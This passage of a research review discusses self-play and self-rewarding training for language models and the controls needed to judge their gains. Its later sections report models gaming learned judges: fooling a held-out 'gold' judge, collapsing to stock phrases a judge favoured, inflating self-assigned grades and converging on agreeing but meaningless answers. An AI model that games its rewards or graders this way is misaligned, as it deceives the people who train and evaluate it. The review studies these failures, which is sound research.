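A task-setter rewarded only for problems the solver fails would learn to write impossible ones. Most recent methods therefore reward problems that the solver gets right some of the time. The solver tries each new problem several times, and the task-setter's reward depends on the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Problems the solver sometimes gets right are also the ones useful for training, because GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail.

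*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies this idea to short Python programs, *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to questions drawn from web documents, and *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) applies it to bugs. The table gives the reward for a valid problem under each rule.

| Pass rate | Absolute Zero | SPICE | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
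| 25% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.2 |

*Absolute Zero* pays most for problems that the solver barely manages, while SPICE pays most at even odds. Choi and colleagues pay the full reward for any bug that the model repairs in one, two or three of four attempts. If its true chance of repairing a bug is p, the bug earns the full reward with probability

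1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is 88% when p is 0.5 and 34% when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a loop of this kind is not a zero-sum game and has no Nash equilibrium. They compare it to a curriculum the model writes for itself. The equilibrium guarantees discussed earlier therefore don't apply, and evidence of gains has to come from tests.

The solver's reward also requires a correct answer. In *Absolute Zero*, a Python interpreter runs each program, so the recorded output is correct by construction. In code repair, unit tests determine whether the answer is correct. SPICE's task-setter takes both the question and the answer from a document that the solver can't see. This ties the answer to a real text, although the task-setter can still misread it. R-Zero, an earlier method that the SPICE team reran for comparison, has its model invent questions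 without documents. The SPICE team thinks such loops stall because errors in the questions and answers build up, and because a task-setter with the same knowledge as the solver can't keep producing questions that are new to it.

### Four kinds of bug in the same programs

A self-generated problem can have a correct answer and still be unrealistic. For example, many edits can make a program fail its tests without resembling a mistake a programmer would make. Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on its own bugs learns to fix bugs written by people.

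Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct plays two roles during training. As the generator, it edits a correct program so that the program still runs but fails at least one unit test. As the fixer, it receives the broken program and the test output, and earns 1 point if its repair passes every test.

Their benchmark, BugSourceBench, has 127 test tasks that took no part in training. Each task comes in four broken versions, with the same instructions and the same tests:

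- Annotators put one to four small mistakes into a correct solution.
- Annotators edited a wrong solution that GPT-5 mini had written.
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model that the researchers went on to train, wrote a wrong solution.
- A stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a wrong solution.

Only the source of the bug varies, so the benchmark can show whether a gain on one source carries over to the others. The human bugs are somewhat artificial because the annotators made them on request.

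The researchers also ran cross-play among checkpoints. A frozen fixer's fix rate fell as the generator trained, so the bugs got harder, and the fix rate on a frozen generator's bugs rose as the fixer trained. The SPICE team found the same pattern. Later task-setters cut a frozen solver's pass rate from 55% to 35%, and later solvers raised the pass rate on a frozen task-setter's questions from 55% to 85%. Cross-play within one run can't show whether the improvement extends to bugs or questions from outside that run.

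The benchmark can. These are the fix rates, in percent:

| Source of the bug | Before training | Fixer trained, generator frozen | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen's errors | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss errors | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

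### Did self-play make the model worse at human bugs?

Self-play raised the model's fix rate on human bugs from 58.3% to 63.7%, and the trained model outperformed the original on all four sources. Choi and colleagues write in their abstract that self-play improves on synthetic bugs while degrading on human-authored ones, but the degradation they describe is a decline from an early peak. During training, the fix rate on outside bugs rose at first and later fell, most strongly on bugs that people wrote or edited.

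However, plain self-play improved only slightly on the original model. It repaired 7 more of the 127 human bugs and just one more of the human-edited bugs. The average gain of 3.3 points is close to its standard error, which is about 3 points if the 508 bugs are treated as independent.

Two tables in the appendix complicate this answer. One compares training with shared and separate weights, and its row for ordinary shared-weight self-play has a fix rate of 31.7% on human bugs and 20.9% on average, far below both the main result and the untrained model. A later checkpoint might explain the difference, but the paper does not say. If so, the fix rate eventually falls below its starting point as training continues.

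The other table repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Self-play lowered the fix rate on human bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one bug. But in 10 of the table's 12 comparisons with the untrained model, the change matches the one in the Qwen experiment to a tenth of a point. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce that many matches, so the table is weak evidence of replication until they are explained.

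### What anchoring adds

Anchored self-play uses a reference pool of 900 bugs, taken in equal numbers from the four sources but from training tasks only. It uses the pool in two ways. In some training episodes, a reference bug replaces the generated one, and only the fixer learns from that episode. The generator also gets a bonus for edits that resemble the reference edits:

reward = difficulty reward + 0.2 · clip(s − B)

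Here s is a score based on the edit's similarity to its five nearest reference edits, measured with a separate model that turns code into vectors. B is a running average of that score, and the clip keeps the bonus within a fixed range. Subtracting B means the generator earns the bonus only for bugs more realistic than its recent ones.

Adding reference bugs alone raised the average fix rate from 29.1% to 29.5%, and adding the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%. Adding both raised it to 36.1%, a gain about three times the sum of the separate gains. Choi and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps the generated bugs realistic while the reference bugs keep the fixer trained on real examples. The frozen-generator baseline also trained on the reference bugs, with roughly equal compute, but reached only 27.9%, so the reference bugs alone don't explain the result.

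The test is less independent for the anchored model than for plain self-play, because the anchored model's reference pool comes from the same four sources as the test bugs. Choi and colleagues ran a stricter test by limiting the pool to either human or model references. With only human references, the fix rate on the two sources of model-written bugs averaged 11.4%, barely above plain self-play's 10.7% and far below the full pool's 21.3%. The skill carried over better from model references, with fix rates of 65.4% on human bugs and 41.7% on human-edited ones, at least as high as with the full pool.

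DebugBench, a collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs in the style of programming-interview puzzles, is outside the reference pool. The untrained model fixed 55.0% of its bugs, the self-play model 58.7% and the anchored model 60.3%. Plain self-play produced most of the gain, and the anchored model's extra 1.6 points could be chance. Anchoring seems to help mainly with the kinds of bug in the pool, which is still useful to a developer who knows what kinds to expect.

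As a further control, the researchers trained the same model to write programs from scratch. Its success rate at writing programs rose from 21.7% to 31.8%, but its fix rate on human-written bugs fell from 58.3% to 55.8%. This makes it less likely that the repair gains simply reflect better programming.

### Queries that drift towards the impossible

Language Self-Play's basic method rewards the Challenger when the solver scores low, with no bonus for tasks of medium difficulty. Kuba and colleagues give examples of the tasks this can produce. After 500 iterations, the Challenger asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in how they approach project-based learning. After 1,000, it asked for instructions for a submarine that dives to 100 metres on one scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language, including a compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

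The full method adds a quality score from 0 to 7 to keep the exchange sensible. A frozen copy of the original model scores each query and answer. Both roles receive this score as a reward, so training pushes both toward clear questions with useful answers.

The outside test used AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o judging the trained model's answers against those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The full method won 40.6% of comparisons, the basic method 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on a public set of prompts 40.9%. These figures count only wins. The paper's baseline for no improvement is a win rate of one third, which assumes that the original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself. But any change in the model's style could make ties rarer, and loss rates are needed to rule out a result such as 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, which would be no improvement.

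Kuba and colleagues also started self-play from the model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method raised its win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while the basic method lowered it to 40.0%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the 2.2-point gain is about one standard error. Changes were larger on particular kinds of prompt. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational prompts, but fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues attribute the loss to the Challenger's orderly style of question. This is the same problem as with the bugs, since the solver gets better at the kind of task its task-setter tends to produce.

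### How much does the task-setter need to learn?

*Absolute Zero* trains a model on three kinds of puzzle about a program: predict its output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. The outside tests are standard programming and maths benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% in maths and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. The training included no maths problems, so the maths gain can't come from practice on similar questions.

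It is less clear how much self-play contributed to these gains. In an experiment with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the full method raised the overall average from 39.8% to 46.8%. When only the solver trained and the task-setter just followed a prompt, the average rose to 45.4%, which is 80% of the full method's gain. In AdvGame's safety training, an attacker that didn't improve produced a similarly large share of the benefit. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the model averages 46.7%, so self-play brought the base model to about the same level as the developer's usual training.

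SPICE reports gains on four base models, averaged over maths and general reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8% to 44.9% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 43.0% to 48.7%, while two OctoThinker models gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* with the published code and the same evaluation, and SPICE had the best average on every model. But SPICE used 20,000 web documents, which the other two lacked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that outside text helps, but weaker evidence about the self-play itself.

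Loops without outside data can keep improving for several rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains vision-language models on problems they create themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after two more rounds.

### From simple games to maths

SPIRAL makes an even longer jump between training and test. Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight maths and general reasoning benchmarks. As a comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are the average scores, in percent:

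| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the benchmarks resembles the games, so the gain can't be partner-relative in the usual sense. It is unclear whether the models learned to reason by playing the games or the games only brought out abilities the models already had.

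Several results point to the second possibility. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that already had instruction or reasoning training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone gave Qwen3-4B-Base nearly the whole gain, raising its score to 43.4%, although a three-card game is unlikely to involve much mathematics. Before self-play, the same model did worse than random play against Gemini 2.0 Flash at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, probably because many of its moves were invalid. After self-play it won 59.5% of games on average, but an instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without any training on the games.

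The choice of opponent also seems to have mattered. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or Mistral Small 3 gave smaller benchmark gains than self-play, and training against a random player made the model collapse. The opponent should have made less difference if any reinforcement learning on these games brought out the same abilities. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in games and maths solutions. Late in training, it found the model working through cases one by one in 72% of the game samples and 71% of the maths samples. This is consistent with a habit carrying over from the games to maths, but the labels can't establish that the games caused it.

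The measured gain also depends on how the base model was prompted. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat its own base model when the base model is given a few worked examples, since adding them requires no training. The SPIRAL table marks the two Qwen base models' scores as using such examples on two of the eight benchmarks. On those two, the 4-billion-parameter model still gained 9.5 and 11.3 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 and 5.4. On the six maths benchmarks, the gain over a well-prompted base model is unknown.

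### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about such gains in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, varying only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| An answer earns 1 point if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
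| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Training this model with correct rewards improved its score by less than 8 points more than training it with random rewards. A 20-point gain from a new self-play method on this model would not show that the method had taught it anything. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with the same uninformative rewards.

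Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clip in GRPO, which limits the relative change in a token's probability in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Even random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to write Python code while reasoning, without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

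The shift toward answers with code doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would have brought accuracy to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 21.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) says the cause is unresolved and describes two other possible explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The other is that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their rewarded answers are wrong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are.

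Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that training with random rewards improved scores on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The gains therefore depend partly on what the model is ready to learn, not just on the quality of the answers.

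Results varied widely between runs. In another of these comparisons, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Researchers who report a single run could mistake luck for a successful method.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and the required answer format, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to format its answer correctly, since the instruction specifies the exact format.

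### Which studies ran the controls

To separate learning from these effects, a self-play study can repeat its training with the same prompts and the same number of updates but random rewards, or with rewards for format alone. It can also try base models from other families, and give the comparison method the same amount of compute. The five main studies here ran only some of these controls.

| Study | Random rewards | Format-only rewards | Base models | Equal compute |
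|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | No | No | Qwen, DeepSeek | Approximately, for the frozen-generator baseline |
| Liu and colleagues (SPIRAL) | No, but a random opponent | No, but imitation of expert games | Qwen, Llama, Octothinker | Same number of steps for one game or three |
| Kuba and colleagues | No | No | Llama only | Not reported |
| *Absolute Zero* | No | No | Qwen, Llama | Not reported |
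| Liu and colleagues (SPICE) | No | No | Qwen, OctoThinker | Same infrastructure, compute not reported |

SPIRAL's training against a random opponent is the nearest substitute for training with random rewards, and its failure is evidence against noise alone producing the gains. But training against a random opponent still rewards legal and sensible moves, so the rewards are not purely random.

*Absolute Zero* raised Llama 3.1-8B's overall average by 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the similar-sized Qwen coding model. Llama may be harder to improve with this kind of training, since reinforcement learning on human-written maths problems with known answers raised it by only 4.5. A smaller gain on Llama therefore doesn't by itself show that a method only brings out existing abilities.

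Testing a second model family does not guarantee protection either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of reasoning task, though not on the others, and that Llama almost never wrote code on those two. Whether random rewards can improve a model depends on the combination of model and task, so the random-reward run has to use the same model and benchmarks as the self-play result.

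Using newer test problems is an easier but partial safeguard. On AIME 2025, a maths competition held after the training cutoffs of all the models Shao and colleagues used, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. SPIRAL's Qwen3 base models gained 7.1 and 5.6 points on the same competition, but Qwen3 was released after the exam, so the problems may already have been in its training data.

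## Self-rewarding loops checked by outside judges and known answers

In most of the loops in the previous section, a Python interpreter, unit tests or a source document determined whether an answer was right. A self-rewarding loop has no such external check, because the model scores its own answers. Testers can rescore the answers with a judge that was not part of the training or, in subjects such as mathematics, compare them with known correct answers.

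### The 2024 loop and its variants

Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid two limits of ordinary preference training. Human raters can hold a model to roughly human level, and a frozen reward model can't improve as the language model does. They trained Llama 2 70B in three rounds. The first was supervised training on human-written examples. The other two used the self-scoring loop described earlier, in which DPO on the model's own best- and worst-scoring answers produces the next model.

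The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model got better at judging, which matters because the loop has no other source of feedback. AlpacaEval is outside the loop, but its judge is another language model. The result is good evidence that the answers became more appealing to that judge, but weaker evidence that they became more accurate. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where an answer's appeal matters little.

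Later variants try to make the self-judgments more reliable. In one, the model also evaluates its own judgments. CREAM gives a preference less weight when successive versions of the model rank the answers differently. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the model judge individual reasoning steps. These scores all still come from the model, though, which can be consistently wrong.

### What an outside judge can miss

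A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Zhu and colleagues cite studies showing that language-model judges tend to favour long answers and answers in their own style. Judges from different developers are also trained on much the same web text, and may make the same errors because of it.

Some researchers try to prevent this through the judge's prompt. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers. The judge may not follow such instructions, so testers also need to vary the style of an answer and see whether its score changes. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies, describes such a test of a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. After a language model had trained against this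 judge, 43% of the gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased the answers.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. The same review cites a finding that nine frontier judges carry only about two effective votes. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Getting two votes from nine judges corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3 votes.

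A stronger judge held back for the final test can also fail. In another study in the review, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, which the researchers treated as the standard. Those answers reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark.

In reward-model overoptimisation, the score from a learned judge keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Known answers make this easy to see. When one small model was trained with a process reward model as its only reward, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In a more extreme case, the judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase, and 94% of the model's outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:".

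When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short training run that shows no overoptimisation is therefore only limited evidence that a longer one won't.

### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu and colleagues, in their November 2026 study, measure how well a model judges its own current answers. Let r(x, y) be the model's score for its answer y to question x, and o(x, y) the score from an outside judge, which they call the oracle. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. They track two averages over the model's answers:

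answer quality = average of o(x, y)

self-reward fidelity = average of 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|

With yes-or-no scores, fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and the oracle agree. Researchers have to measure it again after each round because training changes the kinds of answers the model judges.

Zhu and colleagues ran the loop on two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with questions about general knowledge, reasoning and safety. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per question. The oracle was GPT-5, an outside judge whose verdicts can be wrong. The knowledge and reasoning questions come from benchmarks with answer keys, which would have been a stricter standard. In one safety experiment, replacing GPT-5 with Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, changed the final answer quality by at most one percentage point, compared with a measured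 collapse of about 40 points. The two judges may miss some of the same unsafe answers, but that could hardly explain the collapse.

On safety questions, the same recipe raised the answer quality of Llama-3.1-8B from 89.9% to 92.2% and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 86.6% to 90.1%. But Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, although nobody had tampered with its training. Its fidelity was 71.8% at the start, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

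Fidelity can be misleading on its own. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the oracle whenever the answer is good, so its fidelity equals the answer quality. Such a judge would have scored 89.9% on Llama-3.1-8B's first answers, better than the model's actual 84.8%, but it would be useless for training because it never prefers one answer to another. After the smaller Llama collapsed, its fidelity was 44.4%, almost the same as its answer quality. Approving every answer would produce this result, but so could other patterns of error. Reporting the model's approval rates for good and bad answers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

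### Where improvement turns to decline

Zhu and colleagues tested how accurate the loop's labels need to be by changing some of Llama-3.1-8B's self-assigned labels in the first round of safety training. Answer quality rose to as high as 95.6% when they corrected some of the wrong labels, but rose less or fell when they reversed some of the correct ones.

They also separated two ways bad labels can do harm. The labels damage the answers directly, but they may also damage the model's judgment, which then produces worse labels in the next round. The researchers ran each experiment twice from the same corrupted first round. In rounds two and three, one run used the current model as judge, as the loop normally does, and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. They altered no labels in these later rounds. The table gives the change in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round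 figures are the reported total changes minus the later ones.

| Correct labels reversed | Initial fidelity | First round (shared) | Later rounds, current model as judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 67.8% | – | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

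At an initial fidelity of 72.1%, the bad labels directly lowered answer quality by half a point. Quality then fell another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing with the model, but only 0.1 with the frozen judge. The run at 76.3% is perhaps more worrying for a developer. Its answers improved in the first round, so an outside test then would have been encouraging, but the model's judgment had already deteriorated enough to spoil the next two rounds.

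The loss in later rounds is smaller at 67.8% than at 72.1%. More of the loss at 67.8% may have occurred in the first round, or results may vary by a few points from run to run. The gap between the two kinds of judge is far larger than this difference.

Across all three rounds, the larger Llama went from a gain of 0.3 points at 80.6% fidelity to a loss of 6.1 points at 76.3%. The smaller Llama improved only when the researchers corrected enough labels to raise its fidelity to about 80%. The turning point is therefore similar for these two models on this task, but it does not hold generally. On general-knowledge questions, one Qwen-3-4B run with altered training questions ended slightly worse than it began, even though its fidelity was still nearly 88%.

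Zhu and colleagues trace the feedback to the shared weights. Write g_a for the gradient of the loss used to train the answers and g_j for the gradient of a loss that measures bad judging. A small training step of size η changes the judging loss by about

−η · ⟨g_j, g_a⟩

Learning to answer also improves the judging when the answering gradient, g_a, points in a similar direction to the judging gradient, g_j, but makes the judging worse when bad labels turn g_a far enough away from g_j. The proofs cover a single step, and the evidence that the damage compounds over several rounds comes from the comparison with the frozen judge.

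The loop is also sensitive to its training questions. Zhu and colleagues changed only which questions entered training or the text that accompanied them. Llama-3.1-8B finished at 74.5% with one change and 71.3% with the other, compared with 92.2% without them. Llama-3.2-3B finished at 39.9% and 32.1%, but it fell to 45.4% even with ordinary questions, so the changes don't explain most of its decline.

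### What freezing the judge can and can't do

In ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B finished at about 91.5% with a frozen judge, only slightly below the 92.2% it scored when the judge changed along with the model. When the questions were altered, Qwen-2.5-7B still fell from 86.6% to 79.4% with a frozen judge, almost entirely in the first round. Freezing the judge keeps its mistakes from multiplying but doesn't remove the ones it started with.

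As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues let the judge keep learning but remove part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. With this change, Llama-3.2-3B finished ordinary training at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. That is still 4 points below where it started, so this model would have done better without self-reward training.

Their results also suggest a test that needs few labelled answers and could be run after every round. Estimates based on only 32 answers labelled by a person or a stronger model could distinguish a checkpoint with a true fidelity of 91% from one at 74%.

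A frozen scorer isn't always the safer choice. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that rewarded a model for confidence in its own answer. The model learned to exploit a frozen scorer at about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the model held up for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, scorers that changed with the model also collapsed.

### Rewarding the grade itself

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a more direct form of self-reward. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did a task and then graded their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In a second, the models still graded their work, but an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. The prompts were identical, so any difference between the conditions comes from whether the grade was used as the reward.

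The researchers define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On one-sentence news summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. On judging whether film reviews were positive, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and zero or below when it wasn't.

The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. Even a good summary rarely scores close to 1, so some of the 0.55 probably reflects a mismatch between the two scales rather than overconfidence. The difference between the conditions and the fall in real performance are more informative. Llama's ROUGE score ended near 0.05 when the model set its own reward, compared with about 0.20 in a control run that rewarded ROUGE directly.

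This outcome follows from the incentives, since a model earns the full reward by giving itself a 1, whatever the quality of its work. If honest work earns at most some amount m below 1, inflating the grade earns at least 1 − m more in every round. A model that inflates its grades can still do the task, however. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

Yuan and colleagues' loop is less vulnerable to this problem because DPO trains the model only on its answers, so the model gets no reward for giving high grades. Its judging changes as a side effect of learning to answer, the slower process that Zhu and colleagues measured.

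### How strong must the judge be?

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) kept the judge frozen and varied its instructions. Their method is also called RLSR. They trained a Qwen 2.5 7B model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The original version of the model judged whether each solution was correct, and a program checked the arithmetic to provide ground truth.

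The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With the three less explicit ones, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its reward rose while its real performance got worse. With the most explicit prompt, it gained about 20% over the baseline, roughly as much as a model trained on the program's verdicts. The researchers arrived at that prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce the number of wrong solutions it accepted, which they could count only because they had ground truth. In a subject without it, nobody would have known which of the four prompts was safe until training had already harmed the model, and perhaps not even then.

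They also tested harder problems from a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition. Judged by a frozen copy of itself, the Qwen model reached 43%, which they describe as an 8% improvement. A different model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as judge. The second gain is larger, but both the trained model and the judge changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's strength. The exam has only 20 questions, and the training problems were variants generated to resemble them.

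The GPT-4o judge scored only 42% on the exam itself. A judge can therefore help train a model that is already better at the task than the judge is, since checking an integral is easier than finding one. Simonds and colleagues also found GPT-4o less sensitive to prompt wording than the Qwen judge.

Broader evidence in *Checking the Checkers* also favours strong judges, with exceptions. In one study, models trained with judges that were at most 81% accurate ended up worse than they started, while those trained with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved. In another, researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers. Llama-3-70B approved them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%, but larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

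The strength of the model being judged also matters. One judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes looked more plausible. Simonds and colleagues suspect that their Qwen model stopped improving because its judge was frozen, and they suggest updating the two together. That might help with the plateau, but it would restore the feedback that caused most of the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

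### Rewards from agreement

A model can score its own answers to math problems by majority vote, without reading them. Since the correct answers are known, researchers can plot the reward the model gives itself alongside its true accuracy.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling 32 answers to each problem. They trained it on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those collections. At its peak, the model roughly doubled its initial accuracy with all three training collections. With two of them, it about matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. Random rewards can also raise this model's maths scores substantially, so the size of the gain depends partly on the choice of model.

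On DAPO, the third and largest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers finally reached. It then collapsed, just as the self-awarded reward jumped. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because these answers all agree, they earn the maximum reward. This is a very pure case of partner-relative gain, in which the training partner is the model's own vote.

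Shafayat and colleagues point out that stopping training early avoids the collapse, and that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to choose when to stop. The method therefore still needs some ground truth. The problems used to choose the stopping point are also no longer held out, so the final test needs a different set.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, from March 2026, asked whether better settings could prevent the collapse. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five kinds of self-derived reward and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers per question and penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting led to a rise followed by a fall. The most stable combination they found lasted for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The five rewards failed in different ways:

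| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among possible next tokens | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the answer as a whole | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Text became repetitive |
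| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Text became repetitive |

The formulas explain the last three failures. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 35% and a 100-token answer 0.003%, so the model is rewarded for short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards repetition, because the model gives a very high probability to a phrase it has already repeated several times.

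The researchers also trained the model on 25 maths problems one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether the model's top answer was correct.

### Why wrong majorities do little harm at first

*Checking the Checkers* reports that at the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were, which helps explain the early success. Suppose a model gives 32 answers to a hard problem. Three share the same wrong result, one is correct, and the other 28 are wrong and all different. Majority voting wrongly rewards the three and wrongly fails the correct one, but it rightly gives the other 28 nothing, so 88% of the rewards are right even though the majority answer is wrong.

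This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. If 29 of the 32 answers later share the wrong result and the other three are wrong in different ways, only 9% of the rewards are right. In one run that the review cites, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Studies of such methods therefore need to report reward accuracy throughout training.

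A second reason is the cancelling of errors between questions that Wilson and colleagues described in October 2026. Their formula shows when it works. Let B be the number of questions in an update, ε the share with a wrong majority, ρₑ the average cosine between the errors on different questions, and ρ the average cosine between the correct gradients. If errors and correct gradients are about equally large, the sideways part of the update, relative to the correct update, has size M, where

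M² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

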